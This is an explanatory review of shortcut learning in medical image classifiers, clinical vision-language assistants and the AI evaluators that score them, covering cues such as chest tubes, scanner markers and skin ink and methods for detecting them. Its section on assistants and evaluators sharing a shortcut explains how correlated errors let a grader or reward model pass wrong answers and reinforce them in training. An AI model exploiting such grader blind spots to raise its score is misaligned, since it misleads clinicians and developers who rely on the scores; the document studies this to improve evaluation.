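# Shortcut learning in clinical image-reading assistants and in the AI judges and reward models that grade them

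## Shortcut learning, clinical assistants and the models that grade them

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model adopts a decision rule that relies on a cue unrelated to the finding in question. The rule works on the available data but fails when the cue changes. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging models, lists chest drains, rulers, left-right markers on X-rays, and the identity of the scanner or hospital as examples of such cues.

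The problem now extends to two newer kinds of model. A clinical assistant is a vision-language model that takes a medical image and some text and answers in text. An evaluator is a model that automatically scores the assistant's answers. Developers use evaluators because they are cheaper and faster than expert readers, so an evaluator's scores often determine both the assistant's published results and its next round of training.

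### What counts as a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) drew together cases of a phenomenon that engineers had known under several names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Their toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned to classify them by location. Shape, the rule the researchers intended, would have worked equally well on the training pictures, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

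Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data on which they fail. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new examples drawn in the same way. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule still works. The usual check for overfitting is to test the model on a randomly held-out part of the data. This doesn't detect a shortcut, because the cue it relies on appears in both parts.

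Random errors, such as occasionally misreading a faint shadow, are scattered across patients, while shortcut errors cluster in patients who have the disease without the cue or the cue without the disease. For example, doctors often treat pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a chest tube. A model can therefore score well by finding tubes, but it will miss the patients who have no tube yet and still need the diagnosis.

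The same tube is good evidence if the question is "Is there a chest tube?", so Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, define shortcuts separately for each question. A signal is a shortcut if it is irrelevant to what the question should measure and allows better-than-chance answers without the intended use of the image. An arrow may define the task, and a patient's age may be clinically necessary. The team screened 1,347 exam-style cases containing devices or traces of treatment, confirmed only 9 as shortcut risks and classed 48 as borderline. Excluding every case with a device would have removed many sound questions, although hospital archives may hold a different mix of cases from exam collections. Patient attributes need the same care. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* points out that age can be causally linked to a disease, and that a model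 may encode age internally without its predictions depending on it.

### How an assistant turns an image and a question into text

OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-4 encodes images, as *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) notes, but Google has published the design of its open medical family, MedGemma. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the software first resizes each image to 896 by 896 pixels and passes it to an image encoder, a network with about 400 million parameters. MedGemma follows the architecture of Google's general model Gemma 3, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out the steps that come next:

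1. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. That gives a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches, each represented by a list of numbers.
2. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, which leaves 256 "visual tokens".
3. A linear projection converts each visual token to the same length as the lists of numbers that stand for pieces of words.
4. The visual tokens enter the prompt alongside the question, and the language model produces its answer one token at a time.

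*CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating radiology reports, describes that last step as a chain of predictions. With *I* for the image, *u* for the text prompt and *r* for the answer:

p(r | I, u) = p(r₁ | I, u) × p(r₂ | I, u, r₁) × p(r₃ | I, u, r₁, r₂) × …

Each new token depends on the image, the prompt and everything written so far, but the formula does not fix how much each counts. If the prompt and the opening words of the answer already make the next word likely, the model can do well in training while using the image very little. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "pneumonia" because the question mentions a productive cough and fever, which often appear with pneumonia in its training text.

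In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) review one explanation and test another for why models rely on text more than images, even though an image supplies so many tokens. The first is that the language model has usually been trained on trillions of text tokens, and the image encoder on far less data. The second is that models divide a limited amount of attention (the weights that set how much each token influences the next) over all their input, so each of the hundreds of overlapping image tokens gets little. In the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open general-purpose model, the average text token received 33 times the attention of the average image token. When Wu and colleagues repeated the same audio tokens ten times in a speech model, which added no information, the ratio of text to audio attention per token rose from 1.16 to 8.70.

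It is easy to read too much into these ratios. The image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B still received 54.4% of all attention to the input because there were so many of them. Wu and colleagues also sorted test questions by the ratio in another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Removing the image cut accuracy from 30% to 10% in the fifth of questions where text dominated most, but raised it from 15% to 20% in the fifth where text dominated least. They conclude that the model gives images too little attention on the very questions that require them. A simpler conclusion is that attention per token is a poor guide to whether an answer depends on the image, and Wu and colleagues call the ratio diagnostic rather than causal.

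Changing the inputs gives firmer evidence. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), replacing the image while keeping the text lowered MedGemma's accuracy only from 0.76 to 0.72, but conflicting text pushed every model in the study below chance.

### Where an evaluator acts, and what it receives

Evaluators do three jobs. A judge compares two answers and picks the better one. A checker accepts or rejects a single answer or sentence of a report, and approving a wrong one is called a false acceptance. A reward model produces a score that developers use to train another model. The same language model can do all three jobs, depending on the prompt and how its output is used.

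The most visible use of these graders is scoring benchmarks. In *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tests judges, the judge receives a medical image, a question and two answers, and its choice counts as right if it matches the choice of the doctors who annotated the pair. For whole radiology reports, the evaluator more often compares the assistant's draft with a radiologist's. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna and Wilkens (2026) compared several such graders across body parts and types of scan. They found GREEN the most robust of the existing graders, ahead of more recent ones designed for chest X-rays.

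An evaluator can also choose among several answers before anyone reads them, which is called best-of-N selection. In *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025), the report-writing model MAIRA-2 produced up to 128 drafts for each chest X-ray study, and a sentence-level reward model picked one. A weighted version of the selection scored 0.3575 on F1-CheXbert, compared with 0.3077 for the unweighted version. F1-CheXbert compares labels that software extracts from the generated and reference reports, so this evidence for the reward model also depends on an automatic grader.

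An evaluator's faults can shape the assistant most during training, because whatever raises the score becomes more frequent. For pathology slides, the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward based on ROUGE-L, which measures how much the wording of two texts overlaps. In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) found that ROUGE-L ranked pairs of chest X-ray reports in the same order as radiologists 50.2% of the time, which is about chance. Overlap may work better for pathology diagnoses, but we can't assume that it does.

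Evaluators help hospitals monitor a product after its release. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) checked a commercial detector of bleeding in the skull on 29,766 head CT scans from fourteen hospitals. Nine language models extracted the radiologist's conclusion from each report, and the researchers compared it with the detector's output. The correlation between the detector's output and the reference was 0.522 when GPT-4o alone supplied the reference and 0.571 when all nine models voted, so the detector's apparent performance depended on the choice of evaluator. A more serious problem, which Flanders and colleagues acknowledge, is that the radiologists could see the detector's result as they dictated, so an error that swayed the radiologist would also have entered the reference.

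None of those nine models received a scan. An evaluator given only a reference report can detect departures from that report, but the report may be wrong or incomplete. Schwartz and colleagues observe that if the radiologist and the assistant both omit the same finding, comparing their texts does not reveal the omission.

Their own metric, RadRef, works from the image instead. A vision-language model estimates the probability of each of 69 findings on the X-ray, and RadRef scores the draft's claims against those estimates. On omissions, it agreed with radiologists' rankings in 70.2% of the pairs it could separate, compared with 68.5% for GREEN and 55.8% for RadFact, another reference-based grader. On missed and false findings together, it scored 73.1% and GREEN scored 73.9%. Using the image therefore gave no overall advantage over the best text comparisons, although RadRef, unlike them, can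 run before a radiologist has written a report. The probabilities come mainly from MedGemma-27B, so RadRef will carry over any shortcut in that model. An evaluator given the image may still base its score on the wrong part of it, or not use it at all.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the trouble with accuracy

Several later tests use yes-or-no questions, for which plain accuracy can be very misleading. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the finding that get a "yes", and specificity is the share of cases without it that get a "no". Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, and the Youden index, *J*, is their sum minus 1. Suppose 90 of 100 X-rays show the finding. One model answers "yes" to everything, and another uses the image and is right for 80% of the X-rays with the finding and 80% of those without it.

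| | Always "yes" | Uses the image |
|---|---|---|
| Finding present, answer "yes" | 90 | 72 |
| Finding present, answer "no" | 0 | 18 |
| Finding absent, answer "no" | 0 | 8 |
| Finding absent, answer "yes" | 10 | 2 |
| **Accuracy** | 90% | 80% |
| **Sensitivity** | 100% | 80% |
| **Specificity** | 0% | 80% |
| **Balanced accuracy** | 50% | 80% |
| **Youden index** | 0 | 0.60 |

A useless model can have higher accuracy than a useful one, and this happens with real systems. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) found that every answer from LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical assistant, was "yes". Its accuracy on questions about the presence of a finding was 59.7%, roughly the proportion of those questions for which "yes" was correct. Its balanced accuracy was exactly 50%.

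The Youden index matters just as much for a checker. Here sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and the false-acceptance rate is 1 minus its specificity. If an assistant is right on a share *x* of questions, the checker will report

y = sensitivity × x + false-acceptance rate × (1 − x).

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show from this that the measured difference between two assistants is the true difference multiplied by the checker's *J*. If a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, its *J* is 0.5. Assistants that are right 70% and 80% of the time will then score 75% and 80%, so a ten-point gap becomes five points. At a *J* of 0, every assistant gets the same score. Ordinary accuracy is enough for judges that pick between two answers if the better answer comes first about half the time, because a judge that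 always picks the first will then score about 50%.

A model with a good Youden index can still rely on a shortcut. In an archive where 80% of patients with a pneumothorax and 10% of other patients have a chest tube, a model that only detects tubes has a *J* of 0.70.

### When the assistant and its evaluator share a shortcut

Collot's arithmetic applies the same checker error rate to every assistant. If the rate differs between assistants, the ranking can reverse. Suppose the weaker assistant, which is right 70% of the time, relies on the same cue as the checker, so the checker accepts 80% of its wrong answers instead of 40%. The weaker assistant's score then rises to 87%, while the better assistant's stays at 80%.

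*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows how often two models assessing the same false claims could fail together. If one wrongly accepts 10% of the claims and the other 5%, both would accept 0.5% if their errors were independent and 5% if their errors were fully shared. The rate of joint failure can therefore differ tenfold with no change in either model's error rate.

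Current models should not be assumed to make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more strongly between accurate models and between models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Choosing an evaluator from another model family has limited benefit. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In a second comparison, that share rose slightly. Those experiments used text claims. With a medical image, both models also see the same potential shortcuts, such as a tube or the hospital's marking.

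A patient's lung may have fully re-expanded while the chest tube is still in place. If the assistant answers "pneumothorax" because of the tube, and the checker accepts the answer for the same reason, the benchmark counts a wrong reading as correct. If the same checker also supplies the training reward, the next version of the assistant will rely on tubes a little more. The problem is how to find a shortcut that an assistant and its evaluator share when the score that should reveal the error hides it.

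## Misleading cues found in medical imaging models

When the score is in doubt, a tester has to list the cues a model could exploit and check them one by one. Studies published between 2018 and 2022 identified most of the known cues. Those studies examined classifiers, networks that take an image and return a probability for each finding on a fixed list. A classifier's misleading cues have to be in the pixels because its input includes no question or report.

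Most of these studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the finding than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a cue that is either present or absent, the AUC equals the balanced accuracy, so it is easy to calculate the AUC a model could reach using the cue alone.

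### The hospital and the scanner

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. A neural network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two institutions and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

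The same network did much better on the mixed images from its two training hospitals than on either hospital's images alone, scoring 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients. Knowing the hospital helps a lot in the mixture because about 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the others. The rule "Mount Sinai means pneumonia" therefore has a balanced accuracy of about 86%. When Zech and colleagues ranked the test images by hospital alone, they got an AUC of 0.861.

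They then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
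| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The four unbalanced training sets gave better results on images from the training hospitals and worse results on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that archive held only 39 pneumonia cases, but the direction was the same for all four sets.

A separate network trained to identify the hospital did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It relied partly on the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would have done little to hide the image's source, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

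Using images from a single hospital does not solve the problem either. A network identified without error whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted shades. Zech and colleagues noticed these differences only when they checked afterwards. Labelling also differed between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, a report counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so some of what the network learned about the hospital may have been its labelling policy.

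The problem was more extreme in COVID-19 datasets, because developers often took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negatives from another. A model could then use any difference between the collections to predict the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays, taken from journal figures and websites, and negatives from the NIH archive. Their networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

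The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They tested this because patients in journal figures may have more obvious disease than patients with a positive swab, which could explain the gap without shortcut learning. They also tried simpler networks, which did no better.

DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cues with heat maps, which highlight the regions that most influence a prediction. The highlighted regions included parts of the lungs, but also side markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Heat maps don't show why a region matters, so the researchers also edited the images. In one example, they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive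 one. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect. In another example, moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image raised the odds about 700-fold, because patients in the positive collection tended to be positioned that way.

Some cues also carry over to images from a new hospital. Networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and whether the beam had passed from front to back or the reverse, on X-rays from the other dataset. If either is related to COVID-19 in both datasets, a network that does well in validation at another hospital may still be relying partly on a shortcut.

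An image can reveal its source even without markers or text. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) trained networks on healthy chest X-rays to recognise only altered sharpness or contrast. On COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, these networks separated positive from negative patients with AUCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

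The same team also trained two COVID-19 classifiers. The one trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test set but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside collections. The other, trained on patients whom the same hospitals had seen in the same months, had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on outside data. Choosing between them on internal results would have favored the classifier that did worse on outside data.

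### Marks on the image

Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how the violet ink affects a melanoma classifier that was already on the European market as a medical device. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions, 107 benign and 23 malignant, with and without the ink, so the disease could not differ between the two sets. They also cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

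| | Unmarked | Marked | Marked, then cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign lesions called melanoma (of 107) | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| Melanomas found (of 23) | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| Specificity | 84.1% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

The AUC hardly changed while specificity nearly halved. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and every lesion in the marked set had ink, so the scores rose together. A clinic sees both marked and unmarked lesions and uses a fixed threshold, so the false alarms would be obvious there.

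The researchers suspect that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images, although they did not test this by retraining. Ink can't fully explain the cropped result, which was better than the result for skin with no ink. The surrounding skin, or how much of the frame the lesion filled, probably also mattered.

### Treatment already given

The chest tube is the best-known cue of this kind. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured its effect on a network trained on the NIH archive. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no tube. The original labels did not record tubes, so the radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set for whether one was present.

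Chest tubes were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a tube and 0.77 without one. The overall AUC therefore mostly reflects cases with a tube, although patients without one most need the reading.

This difference does not prove that the network relied on tubes. Untreated cases could be smaller, harder to see or less reliably labelled. A gap can also arise without a misleading cue. In the same paper, a hip-fracture model with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% found only 90.0% of subtle fractures, presumably because they are harder to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use "hidden stratification" for any clinically important subgroup hidden within a single label, whatever the reason for its poor results.

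*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives more direct evidence that the tube is a misleading cue. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women, and the share of patients with tubes also differed by sex. When the researchers balanced the data for tubes, the performance difference between the sexes was no longer statistically significant. A tester who had compared results only by sex would have found a real disparity but probably misidentified its cause.

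### The care process

Unlike tubes and ink, some traces of care are invisible even to a person who knows to look. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of them with a fracture, along with details of the patients and of how the hospital had handled each scan. Image models predicted all 14 of the hospital variables better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

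The perfect score in this result was for recognising the scanner. *ShortKit-ML* misreads it as scanner identity predicting fracture perfectly. Hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image alone. Adding the image to the hospital variables did not improve the prediction.

To see how much of that 0.78 came from the bone, the team kept the fracture cases and chose comparison patients who resembled them more and more closely:

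| Comparison patients matched on | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Those, plus body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Those, plus the hospital variables | 0.52 |

In the last row, the model performed at about chance level. The fractures had not changed, so a model that had learned to detect them should have kept most of its performance.

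Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching test on a different hip-fracture network, developed in Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer variables to match on, so this test was less demanding, but it is still good evidence against assuming that every classifier depends on these cues, and each model therefore needs its own matching test.

### Patient traits

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that models can accurately predict a patient's race from chest X-rays, chest CT scans and mammograms. Radiologists do not expect to find this information in a scan. If a disease label is more common in one racial group, for whatever reason, a model can therefore use race as a cue even when nobody has entered the patient's race.

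The result may not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and that accuracy dropped more at other institutions. The experiments suggested that the models inferred race from other characteristics that differ between the groups, so one shortcut may depend on another. As with age, a model that can predict race does not necessarily use it.

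A team led by Dartmouth Health, an American hospital network, found that models could appear to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient drank beer, although no one supposes that drinking beer visibly changes the knee. In a separate paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) reported that a model could identify the clinical centre from a knee X-ray with more than 95% accuracy. Drinking habits vary from place to place, so recognising the centre is one plausible way for a model to predict whether a patient drinks beer.

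Testing whether a model can predict something absurd, such as whether someone drinks beer from images of their knee, helps reveal misleading cues. The knee contains no intended signal for beer drinking, so any success above chance comes from such cues. Images used to detect pneumonia or a fracture contain both medical signal and misleading cues, so a good score looks like medical skill even when it comes partly from the cues.

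### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Few researchers have repeated these experiments on newer models. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of papers from 2010 to 2024, concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it.

Existing work gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. *Mask of Truth*, published in 2025, masked different parts of medical images and found that convolutional networks, the type behind most of the older results, could still rely on irrelevant regions. The AUC after masking gave strong evidence of this for chest X-rays. Performance showed no sign of it for eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, but a heat map over the correct region could not rule out a shortcut, because the network might be using the wrong feature inside that region.

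Some researchers still assemble data in ways that can create misleading cues. In *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to make chest X-ray classifiers rely less on background and on any single visual property. Their training method raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right, from 0.899 to 0.931. But the training and test images came from the same pool of several hospitals and datasets, so a cue tied to the source could help the classifier on both.

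The team's method of balancing the classes may have added another cue. The collection had too few images of COVID-19 and viral pneumonia, so the team added flipped, rotated, blurred and brightened copies. Based on the published counts, about 3,655 of the 5,000 viral-pneumonia images would be altered copies, compared with none of the normal ones. Blurring, or a heart on the wrong side of the chest, would then strongly predict disease. It is unknown whether the network used these cues, but doing so would raise its score on a test set built the same way.

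*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's performance can collapse on particular findings while its average accuracy conceals the failure. Because the NIH archive labels some already treated patients as positive, the researchers repeated their main result on a dataset in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax. Hidden stratification has therefore carried over to these newer models, though the result does not show that a tube or a scanner caused it.

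No list of cues will be complete. Testers usually divide their data by what the hospital recorded, such as age, sex or department. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses failures caused by properties of the image signal that hospitals don't record. The inverted images at Mount Sinai remained a cue until someone looked at them.

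### From classifiers to assistants and evaluators

An assistant's image encoder receives the same kinds of images as these classifiers, and *ShortKit-ML* warns that a shortcut in a pre-trained model can pass to every task built on it. An assistant may also have access to more shortcuts. Zech's network reduced each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, while MedGemma receives sixteen times as many, so small lettering is easier to read. A classifier could learn only that a certain pattern of white pixels goes with pneumonia, but a language model can also associate the word "portable" with a patient too ill to go to the X-ray department.

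Text can also carry misleading cues. Software may remove the scanner's name from the image but include it in the prompt, along with the reason for the scan and last week's report. An evaluator that never receives the image cannot be misled by ink or contrast, but it can still pick up a cue from the wording of a report or answer.

In the table below, "tested" means a study has measured the effect on an assistant or an evaluator. "Inference" means the entry follows from the classifier results and the model's inputs.

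| Cue | Assistant | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, scanner, contrast and sharpness | Inference: the encoder receives these pixels | Inference: the same holds if the evaluator receives the image; otherwise, a hospital's reporting style could identify it |
| Side markers and burned-in text | Inference: the model may use both the look of the text and its meaning | Inference: an evaluator with the image can read the same text |
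| Skin ink, rulers and arrows | Inference: ink could prompt an answer of "melanoma" | Inference: a checker could accept "melanoma" because of the ink |
| Chest tubes and other signs of treatment | Inference: *MedQA-MM* counted questions at risk, which is not a test of a model's behaviour | Inference: a checker could accept "pneumothorax" because of the tube |
| Scanner metadata, department and order priority | Inference: through the pixels, or directly if the prompt includes them | Inference: directly, if the grading prompt includes them |
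| Age, sex and race | Inference: through the image, and often through the question as well | Inference: a judge could prefer the diagnosis that is typical for the patient described |
| Prior reports and clinical history | Tested: conflicting text misled every model in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* | Inference: a reference report can pass on an AI system's error |
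| Wording of questions and answers | Tested in part: LLaVA-Med-7B's constant "yes" shows that it ignored the image but not which words mattered | Tested for one metric: ROUGE-L, which scores shared wording, did about as well as chance on chest X-ray reports |

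## Testing for a known cue inside an image model

A tester who suspects a cue such as a chest tube has to find out whether the model encodes it and whether the model's answers depend on it. A model encodes a cue if a tester can tell from its internal numbers for an image that the cue is there, but it can encode a cue without using it. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its last layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers to score the disease. Suppose the embedding had only two numbers, one for the edge of the collapsed lung and one for the tube. If the last layer gave the tube's number a weight of zero, a tester could still detect the tube from the embedding, but the tube would not affect the score. In an assistant, a language model replaces that last layer, so a cue's influence may also change with the question.

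### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether an image model encodes a cue. The tester freezes the model, collects its embeddings for many images, and trains the probe to predict a cue, such as the hospital, the patient's sex or the presence of a tube, from the embeddings alone. If the probe beats chance on new patients, the embeddings contain the cue. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* used this method and found that disease models for X-rays, eye images and skin images all encoded demographic traits.

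A probe that fails to find a cue is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because the probe may be too simple. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, examined six models trained to match X-rays with reports, including MedCLIP. A linear probe, which can only weight and add the numbers in an embedding, predicted sex from MedCLIP's embeddings with an AUC of just 0.59, but a probe with one extra layer reached 0.94. Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings showed no clear pattern by sex, age or race, so the absence of a visible pattern doesn't rule out a cue.

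In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 linear probes at successive depths of MedCLIP's image encoder. The probes predicted a disease, either pneumothorax or an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), and the team compared the probes' confidence across patients with different cues. Earlier experiments with artificial cues had suggested that noise spread over the whole image shows up in early layers, while a small pasted square shows up in later ones.

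The confidence curves from Pedersen and colleagues are at most suggestive evidence of shortcuts. On pneumothorax images from the NIH archive, confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks of the encoder and then rose, which they interpret as a sign of the tube. But it rose for pneumothorax patients with and without tubes, and the disease itself could produce a late rise. The final probe's AUC was 0.840 with tubes and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in the same archive. For cardiomegaly in PadChest, a Spanish archive, the AUC was 0.905 and the confidence curves for two makes of scanner were similar. The PadChest curves for pneumothorax rose early, as they might for scanner noise, but one make of scanner had only four positive test images.

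### Where detectors disagree

*ShortKit-ML*, released in April 2026, combines more than 20 detection methods, and its developers benchmarked the 13 that need only embeddings. They used 2,000 X-rays from the CheXpert archive with seven image models, about 1,500 from the MIMIC-CXR archive with four, artificial embeddings with a planted cue, and 10,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. On the X-rays, the detectors looked for sex, age and race, but not for tubes or scanners. Their results often conflicted:

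| Detector | Artificial embeddings | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | All but the weakest planted cue | Sex in most models; age and race in none | All three known cues |
| Clustering, which looks for groups of similar embeddings | Only the stronger cues | Sex, age and race in every model | None |
| Statistical tests on each number in the embedding | Every planted cue | None | All three |
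| Three methods based on how a classifier learns | None | None | All three for one method, none for the others |

On CheXpert, 6 to 8 of the 13 detectors flagged sex, but three of the 13 also flagged every artificial embedding that contained no cue. The developers advise leaving those three out, which reduces the count to between 3 and 5 of 10. A fourth detector, Frequency, gave a false alarm every time on embeddings of 512 numbers, the largest size tested. Some of the real embeddings are longer than that, and Frequency flagged all three attributes in all seven CheXpert models, so it should probably be left out too.

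A small sample or a strict threshold may better explain why the probes in *ShortKit-ML* missed race than the developers' suggestion that the models encode it non-linearly. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish Black from White patients in MIMIC-CXR and got an average AUC of 0.83. They had 182,084 images, while *ShortKit-ML* had fewer than 1,300 MIMIC-CXR images with a recorded race.

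### Whether the model uses what it encodes

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) noted in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it was unclear how to establish whether a model uses the information it encodes. One approach is to remove the information and see whether the model performs worse. Kim and colleagues predicted each number in the embedding from a patient attribute, subtracted the prediction, and retrained a linear disease classifier on the remainder. They repeated this for 24 attributes, 10 findings and six models.

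| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Average AUC lost on findings after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The attribute that was easiest to read from the embedding made almost no difference to the diagnoses. The loss of accuracy depended much more on how strongly an attribute was associated with a finding among the patients, which explained about half of the variation. Heart failure is related to fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart, both visible on an X-ray, so a classifier that loses accuracy without information about heart failure isn't necessarily using a shortcut.

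Removing race information lowered the average difference in the classifiers' AUC between racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070. However, the method removes only linear information. After the subtraction, a more flexible probe could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, and a language model might also be able to use what remained.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues took a different approach in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They varied how strongly a model encoded age and checked whether its unequal treatment of younger and older patients changed too:

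1. They added a branch to the disease network that predicted age from the same internal features.
2. During training, they multiplied the branch's effect on those features by a chosen factor. A positive factor strengthened the encoding of age, and a negative factor weakened it. Using 25 factors with five random starts each gave 125 models.
3. They froze each model and trained a probe to predict age. A smaller error in years meant stronger encoding.
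4. They measured how steeply each model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate changed with the patient's age.
5. They calculated the correlation between the probe's error and this unfairness across the models, leaving out any with an AUC below 0.8. A negative correlation means that models encoding age more strongly are also less fair, which is the sign of a shortcut.

For pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, they ran the test on three versions of the NIH data:

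| Training data | Average age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 (p = 0.016) |
| Biased on purpose | 11.2 years | −0.668 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced | roughly none | 0.116 (not significant) |

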